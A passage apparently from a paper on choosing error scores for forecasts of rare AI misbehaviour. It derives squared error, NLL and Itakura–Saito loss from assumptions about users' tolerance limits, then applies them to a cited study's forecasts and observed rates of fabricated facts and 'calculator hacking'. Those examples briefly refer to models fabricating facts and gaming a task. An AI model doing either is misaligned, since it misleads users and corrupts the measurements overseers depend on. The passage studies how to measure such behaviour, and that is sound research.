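Suppose many users rely on the same forecast, each with a different break-even limit L. The forecast misleads only those whose limits lie between p and t, and each of them has a regret of |t − L|. If w(L) is the relative number of users with limit L, the total regret is

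∫ |t − L| w(L) dL, taken between p and t

Different assumptions about the users turn this total into familiar scores.

| Assumption about the users | w(L) | Total regret | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits spread evenly | 1 | (t − p)²/2 | Squared error |
| Limits spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | 1/L | t ln(t/p) − t + p | NLL penalty |
| The same, with each user's regret divided by L | 1/L² | t/p − ln(t/p) − 1 | Itakura–Saito loss |

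Choosing squared error therefore means assuming that as many users have limits between 300 and 310 per 100,000 as between 0 and 10. Most limits for dangerous failures would be low, so either of the other two is more suitable there. Multiplicative error doesn't match any distribution of limits, because it doesn't always give the best expected result to a forecaster who reports the expected rate, as every score that matches a distribution does.

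The calculation also supports part of the objection. If the users are unknown and varied, it is sensible to minimise an average over plausible limits, so a generic score can be a reasonable choice. Its publisher should say which users it suits. The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the number of failures, so it doesn't apply to perplexity until someone works out how loss relates to harm.

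Williams and colleagues published both the forecasts and the outcomes, so readers can choose the quantity and error measure that suit their decision. Suppose a reader would accept at most 10 cases of any misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. The forecast for fabricated facts was 127 and the actual rate was 322, but both are above the limit, so the error wouldn't change the reader's decision. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 and the actual rate was 35.2, so the reader would have accepted a rate above the limit. Yet NLL ranks the error for fabricated facts as the worse of the two.
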